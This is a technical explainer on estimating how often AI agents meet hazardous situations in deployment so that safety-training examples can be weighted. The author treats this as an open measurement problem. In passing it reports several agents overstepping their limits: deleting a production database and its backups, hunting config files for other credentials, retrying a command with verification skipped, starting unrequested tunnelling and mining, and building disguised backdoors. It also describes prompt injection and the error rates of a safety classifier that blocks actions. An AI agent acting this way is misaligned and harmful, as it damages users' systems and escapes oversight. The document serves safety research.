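# Estimating deployment frequencies of hazardous agent situations to set training weights

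## Why training weights depend on deployment frequency

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by reading files, running commands, or querying databases, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the mix of training tasks, and dangerous situations are often far more common in that mix than in deployment. Importance weights can correct for this by scaling each training example up or down according to how common its kind is in deployment. This works only if the developer knows that frequency, but nobody knows it for most kinds of danger, and it changes with each new agent.

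A user asks a coding agent with write access to a company's live production database to clear out the old test accounts. Some accounts that look like test accounts belong to paying customers. The agent could delete everything that matches, list the rows first, or ask which accounts the user means. This is a hazardous situation, meaning one in which some action available to the agent would cause serious harm, whether or not the agent takes it. If the agent deletes the customers' records, that is a failure. Most of the agent's other work carries no such risk, although much of it looks similar, since people often ask coding agents to delete things.

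Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's tasks in deployment involves a hazardous situation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, uses four tasks for each update to the model. If a developer used the same number and sampled hazards at their deployment rate, a hazard would appear in about 1 of every 2,500 updates. If hazards instead made up 20% of the training tasks, about 59% of updates would include at least one.

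### The identity behind the weights

Sort tasks into classes of situation, or strata. Here there are two, hazardous and ordinary. Let p(s) be the share of deployment tasks that fall in stratum s, and q(s) the share of training tasks. Let f(s) be the average, over tasks in that stratum, of whatever the developer cares about, such as the agent's reward, the cost of its mistakes, or the push that a task gives to the model's parameters. The developer wants the average of f in deployment but can only collect examples from the training mix. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) connects the two:

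Σ p(s) · f(s) = Σ q(s) · (p(s) / q(s)) · f(s) = Σ q(s) · w(s) · f(s), where w(s) = p(s) / q(s)

The average of f under p therefore equals the average of w·f under q. This holds only if the training mix contains tasks from every stratum that occurs in deployment, because no weight can make up for a kind of task that training never included. The tasks within a stratum must also resemble their deployment counterparts. If the synthetic database accidents in training are cruder than the real ones, the weights will correct their frequency but won't make them more realistic.

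| Stratum | Share of deployment (p) | Share of training (q) | Weight (w) | Count in 10,000 training tasks | Count after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.80 | about 1.25 | 8,000 | 9,999 |

Adding 2,000 hazardous tasks and then reducing their weights until together they count as one task improves precision. A natural sample of 10,000 tasks would contain one hazard on average, and with a probability of about 37% it would contain none, so what the agent learned about deletion requests would usually come from a single case or none. The oversampled mix spreads the same total weight over 2,000 different cases.

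The weights can reverse what the agent learns to do. Suppose the agent cannot tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, and that annoying the user by stopping to ask counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful deletion as a loss of 1,000. On the unweighted mix, the average loss is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 for going ahead and 1 for asking, so the agent learns to ask every time. With the weights, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.1 for going ahead and still 1 for asking, so the agent learns to go ahead.

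That second answer looks reckless, and for a production database it probably is, but the fault lies in the figure of 1,000. Under the weighted average, asking becomes the better policy once a wrongful deletion is more than 10,000 (1/p) times as bad as a question. A developer who thinks a wiped customer table is worse than that can put a larger number in the reward. Training on the unweighted mix has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for a deletion by 2,000, a factor that nobody chose and that results from the sampling rate.

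In the ratio p/q, p is harder to obtain than q. The developer chooses q, writes the code that draws the tasks, and can count the draws if the mix shifts during training. But p depends on who uses the agent, what they ask it to do and what permissions they give it, so the developer has to estimate it. A tenfold error in that estimate causes a tenfold error in the hazard weight.

### Where the idea comes from

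The identity is much older than language models. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) trace the sampling technique to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Using it to correct a mismatch between training data and the data seen in later use goes back to Shimodaira (2000), who studied covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs x occur with different frequencies in training and in use, while the relation between an input and its correct output stays the same. Shimodaira corrected for this by weighting each training example by the ratio of the two input densities.

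Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, observe that the ratio is usually unknown and treat estimating it accurately as the central problem of the field. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, describe the classical procedure as first estimating the ratio and then training with it, and warn that errors in the estimate carry over into training.

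An old objection to weighting is that a flexible enough model doesn't need it, because it gets every input right however often each one appears. Sugiyama and colleagues explain that covariate shift distorts learning only when the model is too simple to express the true relation. They answer the objection by noting that very flexible models have higher variance, and that choosing a model of the right complexity requires weights anyway. The objection applies more strongly to today's language models, which are among the most flexible models.

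The objection does not apply to the deletion request, though. When a dangerous request and a harmless one read the same, oversampling the dangerous kind raises the odds in the training data that a request with that wording is dangerous. This changes the relation between input and correct output, which covariate shift assumes is fixed. The case is closer to what Kimura and Hino define as target shift, in which the frequencies of the classes change but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. A flexible model will learn the odds in the training mix very accurately, but those odds will be wrong for deployment. If the agent can inspect the rows and find out which accounts are real, the objection regains much of its force and the weights matter less.

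Oversampling hazards does not make importance weighting unstable. Instability arises when a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average, and the largest weight in the table is about 1.25. The weighted sample has an effective size of about 80% of its actual size, so 10,000 weighted tasks give roughly the precision of 8,000 equally weighted ones. Weighting would become unstable if the training mix had too few examples of an ordinary task that users request constantly, because each of those examples would need a large weight.

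### Rare events in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem in control tasks, where a gust of wind or a broken cable can decide the outcome. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied systems in which an accident happens at each step with a small probability ε, regardless of what the agent does. They assumed a simulator in which the experimenter can raise that probability to ε̂. Each step with an accident then receives the weight ε/ε̂, and every other step receives (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). These are the two weights in the table, in different notation. Their algorithm also adjusts ε̂ as it runs, moving it towards the share of the total value that accidents account for.

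In one test on small random environments, where accidents had a probability of 1 in 1,000, their method estimated the value better than the standard learning method, even though they gave the standard method 2,300 times as many simulated steps. In another test, they simulated a telecommunications network joining ten cities, where each link fails about once in four years. Their algorithm converged on a simulated failure rate of about once every 54 days for each link.

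All of this needs the true ε, which Frank and colleagues take as given. They suggest that it might come from a network's known average failure rate. In their conclusion, they say that ε could be learned from data but expect this to be difficult in practice. The method also evaluates a fixed policy, meaning a fixed way of choosing actions, without improving it.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) went on to improve the policy in *OFFER*, short for off-environment reinforcement learning. The agent practises in an altered simulator to learn about the true environment. Each update is weighted by the probability of the whole sequence of events in the true environment divided by its probability in the simulator. A second procedure adjusts the simulator so that the updates vary less, which also identifies the rare events that deserve more practice.

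Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard control benchmark, modified so that in 1% of episodes the landscape shifts and all penalties grow a thousandfold. Ordinary training made almost no progress on the overall score because it trained mostly on normal episodes, while OFFER came to sample the rare event about 80% of the time and learned to handle it. In a second version, the agent could not observe whether the rare event was under way, so it had to find one policy for both cases. OFFER sampled the event about 90% of the time there. The right compromise in this version depends on how probable the event is and how much worse its penalties are, as it does for the coding agent with the ambiguous request.

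The true probability is an input here too. It appears in the numerator of every weight, but the experimenters set it to 0.01, and the paper does not discuss how to estimate it. Treating the probability as known is reasonable for a benchmark, and it may be nearly accurate for a physical system with decades of maintenance records, but a new software agent has no such records.

The hazards an agent meets also depend on its own behaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, reports that during reinforcement learning the agent started tool calls that led to tunnelling and mining no prompt had asked for. A coding agent that tends to fetch broad credentials early in a task will be one command away from disaster more often than a cautious agent given the same requests. So p depends on both the agent and its users, whereas Frank and colleagues could treat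 ε as a property of the network.

### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published an account of setting an agent's safety-training weights from measured deployment frequencies. Published recipes set the proportions in other ways. This finding is tentative because laboratories disclose their training mixes selectively, and such an account could be in a less prominent document.

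Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of safety training. The company trained a separate safety model and later merged its behaviour into the released one. During the safety model's reinforcement learning, safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the training mix, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so harmful tasks were about 4% of the whole. Most were single-turn requests, but some involved dangerous tool calls or prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that the agent reads. Reflection AI dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably, so the mix depended partly on difficulty. The report's account of safety training does not tie any of these shares to how often such situations occur in use. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance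 with harmless ones fell by 10.5%, a familiar side effect. The later merging stage recovered most of the lost compliance but lost about half of the gain in refusals. Nobody has reported a comparison showing whether frequency-based weights would have reduced that swing.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) addresses the same side effect, over-refusal, by adding benign data. Its fine-tuning set combines 28,705 safety trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps through a task, with 50,000 benign ones, so safety cases make up about 36% of the data. The benign share partly acts as a training weight, but its stated aim is to avoid over-refusal, not to match a measured rate. The safety scenarios for ROME were collected, bought and synthesised with realism and coverage in mind. Those criteria affect whether training hazards resemble real ones, but they don't determine how many to include.

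Current safety work uses both measured rates and importance weights for evaluation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how researchers oversample inputs likely to cause failures and then reweight the results to estimate risk under the original distribution, including for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved across about 1.3 million real conversations, and used the conversations to forecast the misbehaviour of unreleased models. They present the forecasts as an aid to risk assessment and release decisions. Their rates measure how often models failed, but setting a training weight requires the frequency of the hazardous situation itself, including the times the model behaved well.

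A developer could set weights from evidence in three ways. The most direct is to count hazardous situations in deployment logs, the stored records of real use, using a classifier or a language-model judge to identify them. Another is to train a classifier to tell deployment examples from training examples and convert its output into the ratio p/q, without estimating p separately. If the agent has not been released, there are no logs, and the developer has to project from an earlier agent, much as Williams and colleagues do when they replay an older model's conversations with a new model. Counting and projection both require a rule for deciding which contexts are hazardous.

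## Defining a hazardous situation so that it can be counted

Suppose a developer searches an agent's deployment logs and finds that it wrongly deleted customer records in 1 of every million tasks. This failure rate is the product of two quantities:

failure rate = situation rate × chance of failing in the situation

The training weight depends on the situation rate, which the developer cannot work out from the failure rate alone. Dangerous deletion requests might make up 1 in 10,000 tasks, with the agent mishandling 1% of them, or 1 in 100 tasks, with the agent mishandling 0.01%. Both cases produce one failure per million tasks, but the weight would be 100 times larger in the second. The problem gets worse as agents get safer, because an agent that never fails has a failure rate of zero whether it receives such requests every hour or never.

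A small edit to the agent can also change the failure rate while the situations stay the same. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports such an experiment on Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. When the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent, the share of runs in which the agent did more than it was asked to do rose from 0% to 17.1%. A developer who inferred the number of hazardous situations from the number of failures would have found none before the sentence was removed.

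Benchmarks usually measure the second factor, the chance of failing. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, and varied how clearly each instruction stated the action and its target. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, by changing the wrong object or doing more than the task required. They modelled the tasks on documented accidents and known tool behaviour. One accident they describe closely resembles the deletion example. An agent working on a test environment at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. But Ji and colleagues chose the mix of clear and vague instructions, so their results don't show how often real users write vague ones.

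Incident collections have the opposite gap, since they list failures but not how many tasks agents attempted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of them from its own evaluations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records, of which 38% involve actual harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 reports of real-world incidents and safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall percentage therefore depends mostly on the registry's mix of record types.

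Road safety researchers call the missing quantity exposure. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that a self-driving fleet has more crashes if it drives more miles or meets harder conditions, so a crash count alone does not measure risk. Dividing by miles is enough only if the comparison also matches geography and road type. For a training weight, the exposure is the situation rate. Nothing records this rate automatically, as an odometer records miles, so the developer has to decide what to count.

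### Which actions count as available

Taken literally, the definition of a hazardous situation covers almost everything a coding agent does, because it includes any situation where the agent could take a harmful action. An agent with command-line access could wipe the disk while fixing a spelling mistake, so the rate of hazardous situations would be near 100% and useless as a guide to training.

A workable rule has to include only the harmful actions that an agent might plausibly take while attempting the task. The standard of plausibility should come from a fixed range of agents, such as several models of different quality, not the agent under study. Otherwise the situation rate will fall as that agent improves, and the two factors will be mixed together again.

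A developer can start from an existing list of harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Its default settings include more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling security logs, searching for usable credentials, and pushing changes that bypass review. The classifier only evaluates actions the agent has proposed, so counting its blocks measures attempts. To count situations, a detector must also include sessions in which the agent could have proposed a harmful action but didn't, such as those where it stopped and asked the user.

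Safeguards complicate the rule. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete rows, deletion is not an available action, so the request is not hazardous in this respect. If a person has to approve each deletion, deletion is available, but the person may block it. It makes sense to record the approval step separately, because the developer may later remove it.

### Hazards from outside and hazards the agent creates

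Some hazards exist before the agent acts, such as a vague user request, broad permissions granted by an administrator, or hostile instructions in a file the agent must read. Others exist only because of what the agent did earlier in the task.

Anthropic gives examples of both from its internal incident log. In one, the danger came with the request. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only local ones. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. Using a token meant for different work would have let it cause damage that it could not have caused when the task began. In a third, a deployment command failed a check, and the agent retried it with a setting that skips verification.

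Agents also change their surroundings on ordinary tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. On system tasks, they altered the working environment in up to 53% of runs, for example by installing dependencies. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but they can soon put two agents with the same task in different situations.

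The rare events that Frank and colleagues studied were all external. A hostile web page is only partly external, because it exists whatever the agent does, but the agent encounters it only by opening it.

The frequency of external hazards should carry over to a new agent as long as its users and their requests stay the same. Training is meant to change the habits that produce agent-created hazards, so the frequency of those hazards will not carry over. If the weights depended on that frequency, the developer would have to estimate it again after every update.

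### Why the weight belongs on the task

The probability of a trajectory has three parts. Let x be the task, including the request, the permissions, and the state of the files and systems at the start. Let π be the policy, meaning the agent's probability of choosing action a(t) given the history h(t), and let E be the probability that the environment responds with o(t). In deployment,

P(trajectory) = p(x) · Π π(a(t) | h(t)) · Π E(o(t) | h(t), a(t))

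where Π multiplies over all the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the same factorisation in standard notation. During training, the developer draws the task from q(x) instead of p(x). If the same policy acts and the environment responds in the same way, the importance weight for the whole trajectory is

[p(x) · Ππ · ΠE] / [q(x) · Ππ · ΠE] = p(x) / q(x)

The policy and environment terms cancel, leaving only the task frequencies. Ciosek and Whiteson derive a more general weight in which the policy terms also cancel, but a ratio for the environment remains because their method alters the simulator's responses.

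Suppose server maintenance makes up 2% of tasks in deployment and 20% in training, so its weight is 0.1. The current agent fetches broad credentials in 30% of maintenance tasks, which puts it in a hazardous state in 6% of all training tasks. Weighting reduces that share to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%, the same as the agent's rate in deployment (0.02 × 0.3). The developer doesn't need to estimate the 30% to get this result.

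Suppose the developer instead weights trajectories by whether they reach the hazardous state, using logs from an older agent that fetched credentials in only 10% of maintenance tasks. The state appears in 0.2% of the logged tasks and 6% of the training tasks, so trajectories that reach it get a weight of about 0.033 and all others get about 1.06. The weighted frequency of the state is then a third of what it should be for the current agent. Within the same maintenance task, a run in which the agent fetched the credentials also counts about 1/32 as much as a run in which it did not, so the agent learns little from the damage that the credentials lead to.

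The cancellation requires on-policy training, in which each update uses trajectories that the current version of the agent has just produced. If an older version produced them, the developer needs a further ratio to correct for the difference between the two policies. A similar problem arises when training episodes begin partway through a recorded session, at the moment of danger. The recorded context then serves as the task, and its frequency depends on a different agent's choices. A developer who builds safety tasks this way does need to know how often the current agent reaches hazardous states.

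The environment, including the people in it, must also respond as it does in deployment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. If a simulated user in training rejected half of them, harmful commands would run less often than in real use, and a weight on the task would not correct the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that the environment terms drop out of the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, so the developer doesn't need to write down a formula for the environment. However, an unrealistic environment still produces the wrong trajectories.

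The weights are more stable if the developer decides at the start of an episode whether the task will contain an injection (hostile instructions in a tool result), rather than deciding separately for each tool result. Suppose each task involves 50 tool results, and the developer raises the chance of an injection in each one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Only about 0.5% of training runs would then contain no injection, and each of those would need a weight of about 193. If the developer instead decides at the start and puts an injection in 20% of training tasks, against about 0.5% in deployment, the weights are 0.025 for tasks with an injection and 1.24 for tasks without one. The hazard is then part of x, and the policy determines whether the agent opens the affected page. However, p(x) now has to be the frequency of tasks whose surroundings contain a hostile page, while logs record only the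 pages that some agent opened.

### What Anthropic measured in its tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains one of the few published measurements of how risky agents' real work is. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own software on Claude models. Claude examined each call in context and scored its risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). It also scored autonomy, or how independently the agent was working. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels in between, and it treats the scores as comparative rather than precise. It then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

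Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 0.8% of calls as taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none.

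The 0.8% is the share of calls that are irreversible, not the rate of hazardous situations, so the true share of hazardous calls could be higher or lower. Most emails to customers are irreversible but correct. Conversely, an agent that lists the matching accounts and asks before deleting them makes no irreversible call, even though the situation was hazardous.

A developer also cannot combine the percentages to find how many irreversible actions had no safeguard. If safeguards were equally common for reversible and irreversible actions, the answer would be 0.8% × 20% = 0.16% of calls, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8% given the published totals. Oversight does vary by task, with some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

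The cluster averages have a similar limit because they don't show how the scores are distributed. Deploying fixes to production web applications had an average risk of 3.6, which could come from calls that all score close to 3.6 or from a mix in which 71% score 1 and 29% score 10. A training weight depends on the share of calls above some threshold of harm, and that share differs greatly between the two cases.

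The cluster with the highest listed risk, at 6.0, involved building backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many of these cases were evaluations, but it cannot reliably tell tests from production use. Counting tests as production use inflates frequency estimates most for the rarest hazards, because testers concentrate on them. If 9 out of 10 apparent credential thefts in the logs are tests, a developer who counts all 10 will set the weight for that stratum ten times too high.

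### Calls, sessions and tasks

Developers sample tasks during training, not individual tool calls, so a rate per call has to be converted to a share of sessions. Suppose 0.8% of calls are irreversible and every session has 50 calls, for an average of 0.4 irreversible calls per session. If no session has more than one, 40% of sessions contain an irreversible call. If calls are independent, the share is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. If the irreversible calls all fall in sessions that contain nothing else, the share is only 0.8%.

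Irreversible calls are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that sends customer emails will probably send several in a session. If affected sessions contained four irreversible calls each, they would make up 10% of all sessions. For a stratum that makes up 20% of training, the same measured rate could lead the developer to use a weight anywhere from 0.04 to 2. To narrow this range, the developer needs to know which calls belong to the same session, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

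Rates per call also change with how the agent works. If a new version checks twice as many files before each deletion, most of the additional calls are harmless, so the hazard rate per call drops even though users are asking for the same things and the rate per task stays the same.

Sampling by call creates a further bias, because a session with 200 calls is 40 times as likely to appear in the sample as a session with 5. Anthropic notes that its sample over-represents long workflows for this reason. Here is an invented set of 1,000 sessions in which long ones are more often hazardous:

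| Type of session | Sessions | Calls in each | Total calls | Hazardous sessions | Calls in hazardous sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900 | 5 | 4,500 | 18 | 90 |
| Long | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 30 | 6,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 24,500 | 48 | 6,090 |

In this example, 4.8% of the sessions are hazardous, but 24.9% of randomly drawn calls come from a hazardous session. To correct this, the developer gives each sampled call a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of calls in its session. Each session then contributes the same expected total weight, regardless of its length, and the estimate returns to 4.8%. The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few calls from short sessions dominate it. The effective sample size is about 23% of the number of calls drawn.

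The method also needs a label for the whole session. If the detector labels only the sampled call, weighting by 1/n gives the average share of hazardous calls in a session, not the share of sessions that contain one. To recover the share of sessions, the developer weights each sampled hazardous call by 1/h, where h is the number of hazardous calls in its session, and divides the sum of these weights by the sum of 1/n over all sampled calls. Finding h requires examining the whole session for every sampled hazardous call. A developer who can link calls into sessions would do better to sample sessions from the start.

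A session may still be the wrong unit, because people often give a coding agent several unrelated tasks in one sitting, while a training episode usually covers one. Anthropic measures Claude Code's working time by turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted. A turn more closely matches an episode that begins with one request and ends with the agent's answer, provided the developer keeps the earlier conversation as part of the task.

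### How finely to divide the strata

Putting all hazardous situations in a single stratum hides large differences in how often agents cause collateral damage. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in simulated settings with different hazards and in a matching version without hazards. Collateral damage occurred in 1.5% of runs without a hazard, 5.9% with an injected instruction, and 25.2% with a boundary the agent was not supposed to cross.

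Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of injection and boundary tasks, but 95% of the hazards in deployment are injections. The average damage rate is about 15.6% in training and 6.9% in deployment. One weight for both kinds leaves the damage overstated more than twofold, even if the developer knows the total frequency of hazards exactly. In general, if stratum s contains several kinds of situation k, the error from giving them all the same weight is

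p(s) · Σ [q(k | s) − p(k | s)] · f(k)

where the sum runs over the kinds and f(k) is the average outcome for each. The error disappears if training has the same mix of kinds as deployment, or if the outcomes are the same for all of them. Splitting a stratum is useful only when both conditions fail.

If hazardous situations are divided too finely, most categories will contain no logged cases. Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of their 69 task families, which gives 2,208 combinations. If 1 in 10,000 tasks is hazardous, a million logged tasks contain about 100 hazards. With each combination as a separate stratum, nearly all the strata would be empty and would receive a weight of zero. The nine broad kinds of system that the benchmark covers would have about 11 hazards each on average, with a typical random error of about 30% in each count.

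Separate strata for each kind of hazard also miss cases where hazards occur together. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* found that 18.9% of the failures in runs with several hazards appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. Adding a stratum for every combination would worsen the shortage of cases.

With only 100 hazards to divide, a developer might split them by whether a mistake would stay contained or reach shared systems, and by whether the danger lies in the request or in material the agent reads. That gives four strata averaging 25 cases each, with a random error of about 20% per stratum. The first split is useful even though Ji and colleagues found that cues about how far the damage could spread barely changed whether agents acted. An agent may be equally careless with a test database and a production database, but the loss in production is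 far greater, and the developer's average includes the size of the loss.

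## Counting hazards in deployment logs with imperfect detectors

A reviewer looking for the 100 or so hazards in a million logged tasks would need about 83,000 hours at five minutes per task, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. In practice, the developer draws a sample of logs and labels it with a detector, typically a language model given a written definition of the hazard. People then check a small part of the labels by hand, and the developer uses their findings to correct the flagged share for the detector's errors.

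Content moderators already work this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to posts that break a given policy. A uniform sample would consist almost entirely of harmless posts, so Pinterest samples more heavily from posts with many views and a high risk score from an existing safety model. It records the probability of drawing each post and divides by it in the estimate, which applies the same importance-weighting identity to measuring a frequency. The risk score only affects which posts enter the sample, and a separate language model labels them.

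Over a year of daily runs, using the score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but relying on it too heavily, by weighting by its fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times wider again because a few items with extreme weights dominated the estimate. An agent developer could similarly favour sessions that contain delete commands or production credentials. Every other session still needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out its hazards.

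### From the flagged share to the true share

Let p be the true prevalence of hazardous items and F the share that the detector flags. Let r be its sensitivity, the share of hazardous items it flags, and e its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. The flags consist of hazards it catches and harmless items it flags by mistake:

F = r·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (r − e)·p

Solving for p gives

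p = (F − e) / (r − e)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the flags that would appear if there were no hazards, then scales up the remainder to allow for missed hazards. If a detector flags hazardous and harmless items equally often, the denominator is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the detector's flags then carry no information about prevalence.

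The correction can be tiny. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a detector to find security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of the skills. On 200 labelled skills, the detector caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 benign ones, so r was 82.5% and e was 5.8%. The corrected prevalence was 26.5%. The paper attributes the small change to the low false positive rate, but the errors also nearly cancelled, with false alarms adding about 4.3 percentage points to the flagged share and misses removing about 4.6.

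*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false alarms and missed hazards cancel at a prevalence of e / (e + 1 − r), which is about 25% for the skills detector. The raw share is too high below that prevalence and too low above it, and rare hazards are far below it. Dobi and colleagues express the relative error of the raw share at prevalence p as roughly e/p − (1 − r + e). Missed hazards can reduce the count by at most 100%, but the false-alarm term, e/p, grows without limit as p shrinks.

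### What the auto mode figures imply

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% (about 9) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone further than its user authorised. Both rates are for actions agents proposed, not for hazardous situations, but they can illustrate how a detector of this quality would perform on a rare hazard.

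Suppose 1 in 10,000 tool calls is dangerous, and a detector flags 83% of dangerous calls and 0.4% of safe ones. The flagged share is 0.83 × 0.0001 + 0.004 × 0.9999, or about 0.408%, which is about 41 times the true rate. Only about 1 flag in 49 is real. If the developer knows both error rates exactly, correcting for these errors recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the developer uses a false positive rate of 0.4% when it is really 0.41%, the corrected estimate is about 2.2 times too high. If it is really 0.39%, the estimate is negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists two main faults of this method. It often gives negative estimates, and its users treat the error rates as known when they have only estimated them.

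A test on 10,000 calls cannot distinguish 0.40% from 0.41%, because its standard error is about 0.06 percentage points. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate when the detector labels n logs and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ hazardous items to measure its error rates:

variance ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)²·e(1 − e)/m₀ + p²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − e)²

With a million logs and Anthropic's sample sizes, the term for the false positive rate accounts for 99% of the variance. The standard error is 7.7 per 10,000, while the true value is 1 per 10,000. Running the detector on more logs or collecting more dangerous actions would hardly help. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rare violations and plan their validation labelling around harmless items.

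With a hazard this rare, the developer would get a better estimate by having people label 10,000 random calls and counting the dangerous ones. The standard error would be 1 per 10,000, about an eighth of the detector-based estimate's. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, a detector with these error rates gives a better estimate than direct counting only when more than about 0.7% of calls are dangerous.

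Anthropic does not describe how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were harmless, and a developer would need to know this to estimate prevalence. The classifier blocked about 40 of the calls (0.4%). If Anthropic counted every block in ordinary traffic as a false alarm, then e equals F by construction, and the corrected prevalence for that traffic is zero no matter how many of the 40 calls were dangerous.

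The sensitivity is also uncertain, but this matters less. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. If the classifier missed 30%, an estimate that assumed 17% would be only 16% too low. However, the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, and dangerous actions that people notice may also be easier for a classifier to detect.

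A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), supports this suspicion. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers rejected (about 4%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (about 12%). A miss rate measured only on the rejected commands would have been less than half the overall rate of 11%.

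The classifier detects harmful actions rather than hazardous situations, which is a bigger problem for training weights than any of these errors. Suppose the agent attempts the harmful action in 1% of hazardous situations, so the classifier has nothing to block in the other 99%. The difference r − e then falls from 0.826 to 0.01 × 0.826, or about 0.008. An uncertainty of 0.06 percentage points in the false positive rate then produces an uncertainty of nearly 8 percentage points in the estimated share of hazardous situations. A detector that looks for situations would avoid this problem, but its error rates would have to be measured separately.

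### Auditing both flagged and unflagged sessions

A two-phase audit removes the need to know the false positive rate in advance. The detector sorts all the sessions into flagged and unflagged, and people then label a random sample from each pile. The estimate is

p = F · (hazardous share of flagged sessions) + (1 − F) · (hazardous share of unflagged sessions)

Suppose a detector flags 4,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, and the audit gives these results:

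| Pile | Sessions | Audited | Hazards found | Estimated hazards | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 500 | 10 | 80 | 44 to 146 |
| Unflagged | 996,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 600 |

Labeling 500 sessions is enough to estimate the share of hazards in the flagged pile because hazards make up 2% of it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged pile. Finding no hazards in 5,000 of its sessions still allows a rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, or about 600 hazards across all 996,000 sessions. The total across both piles could be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 700. If hazards make up 20% of training tasks, their weight could be anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.0034.

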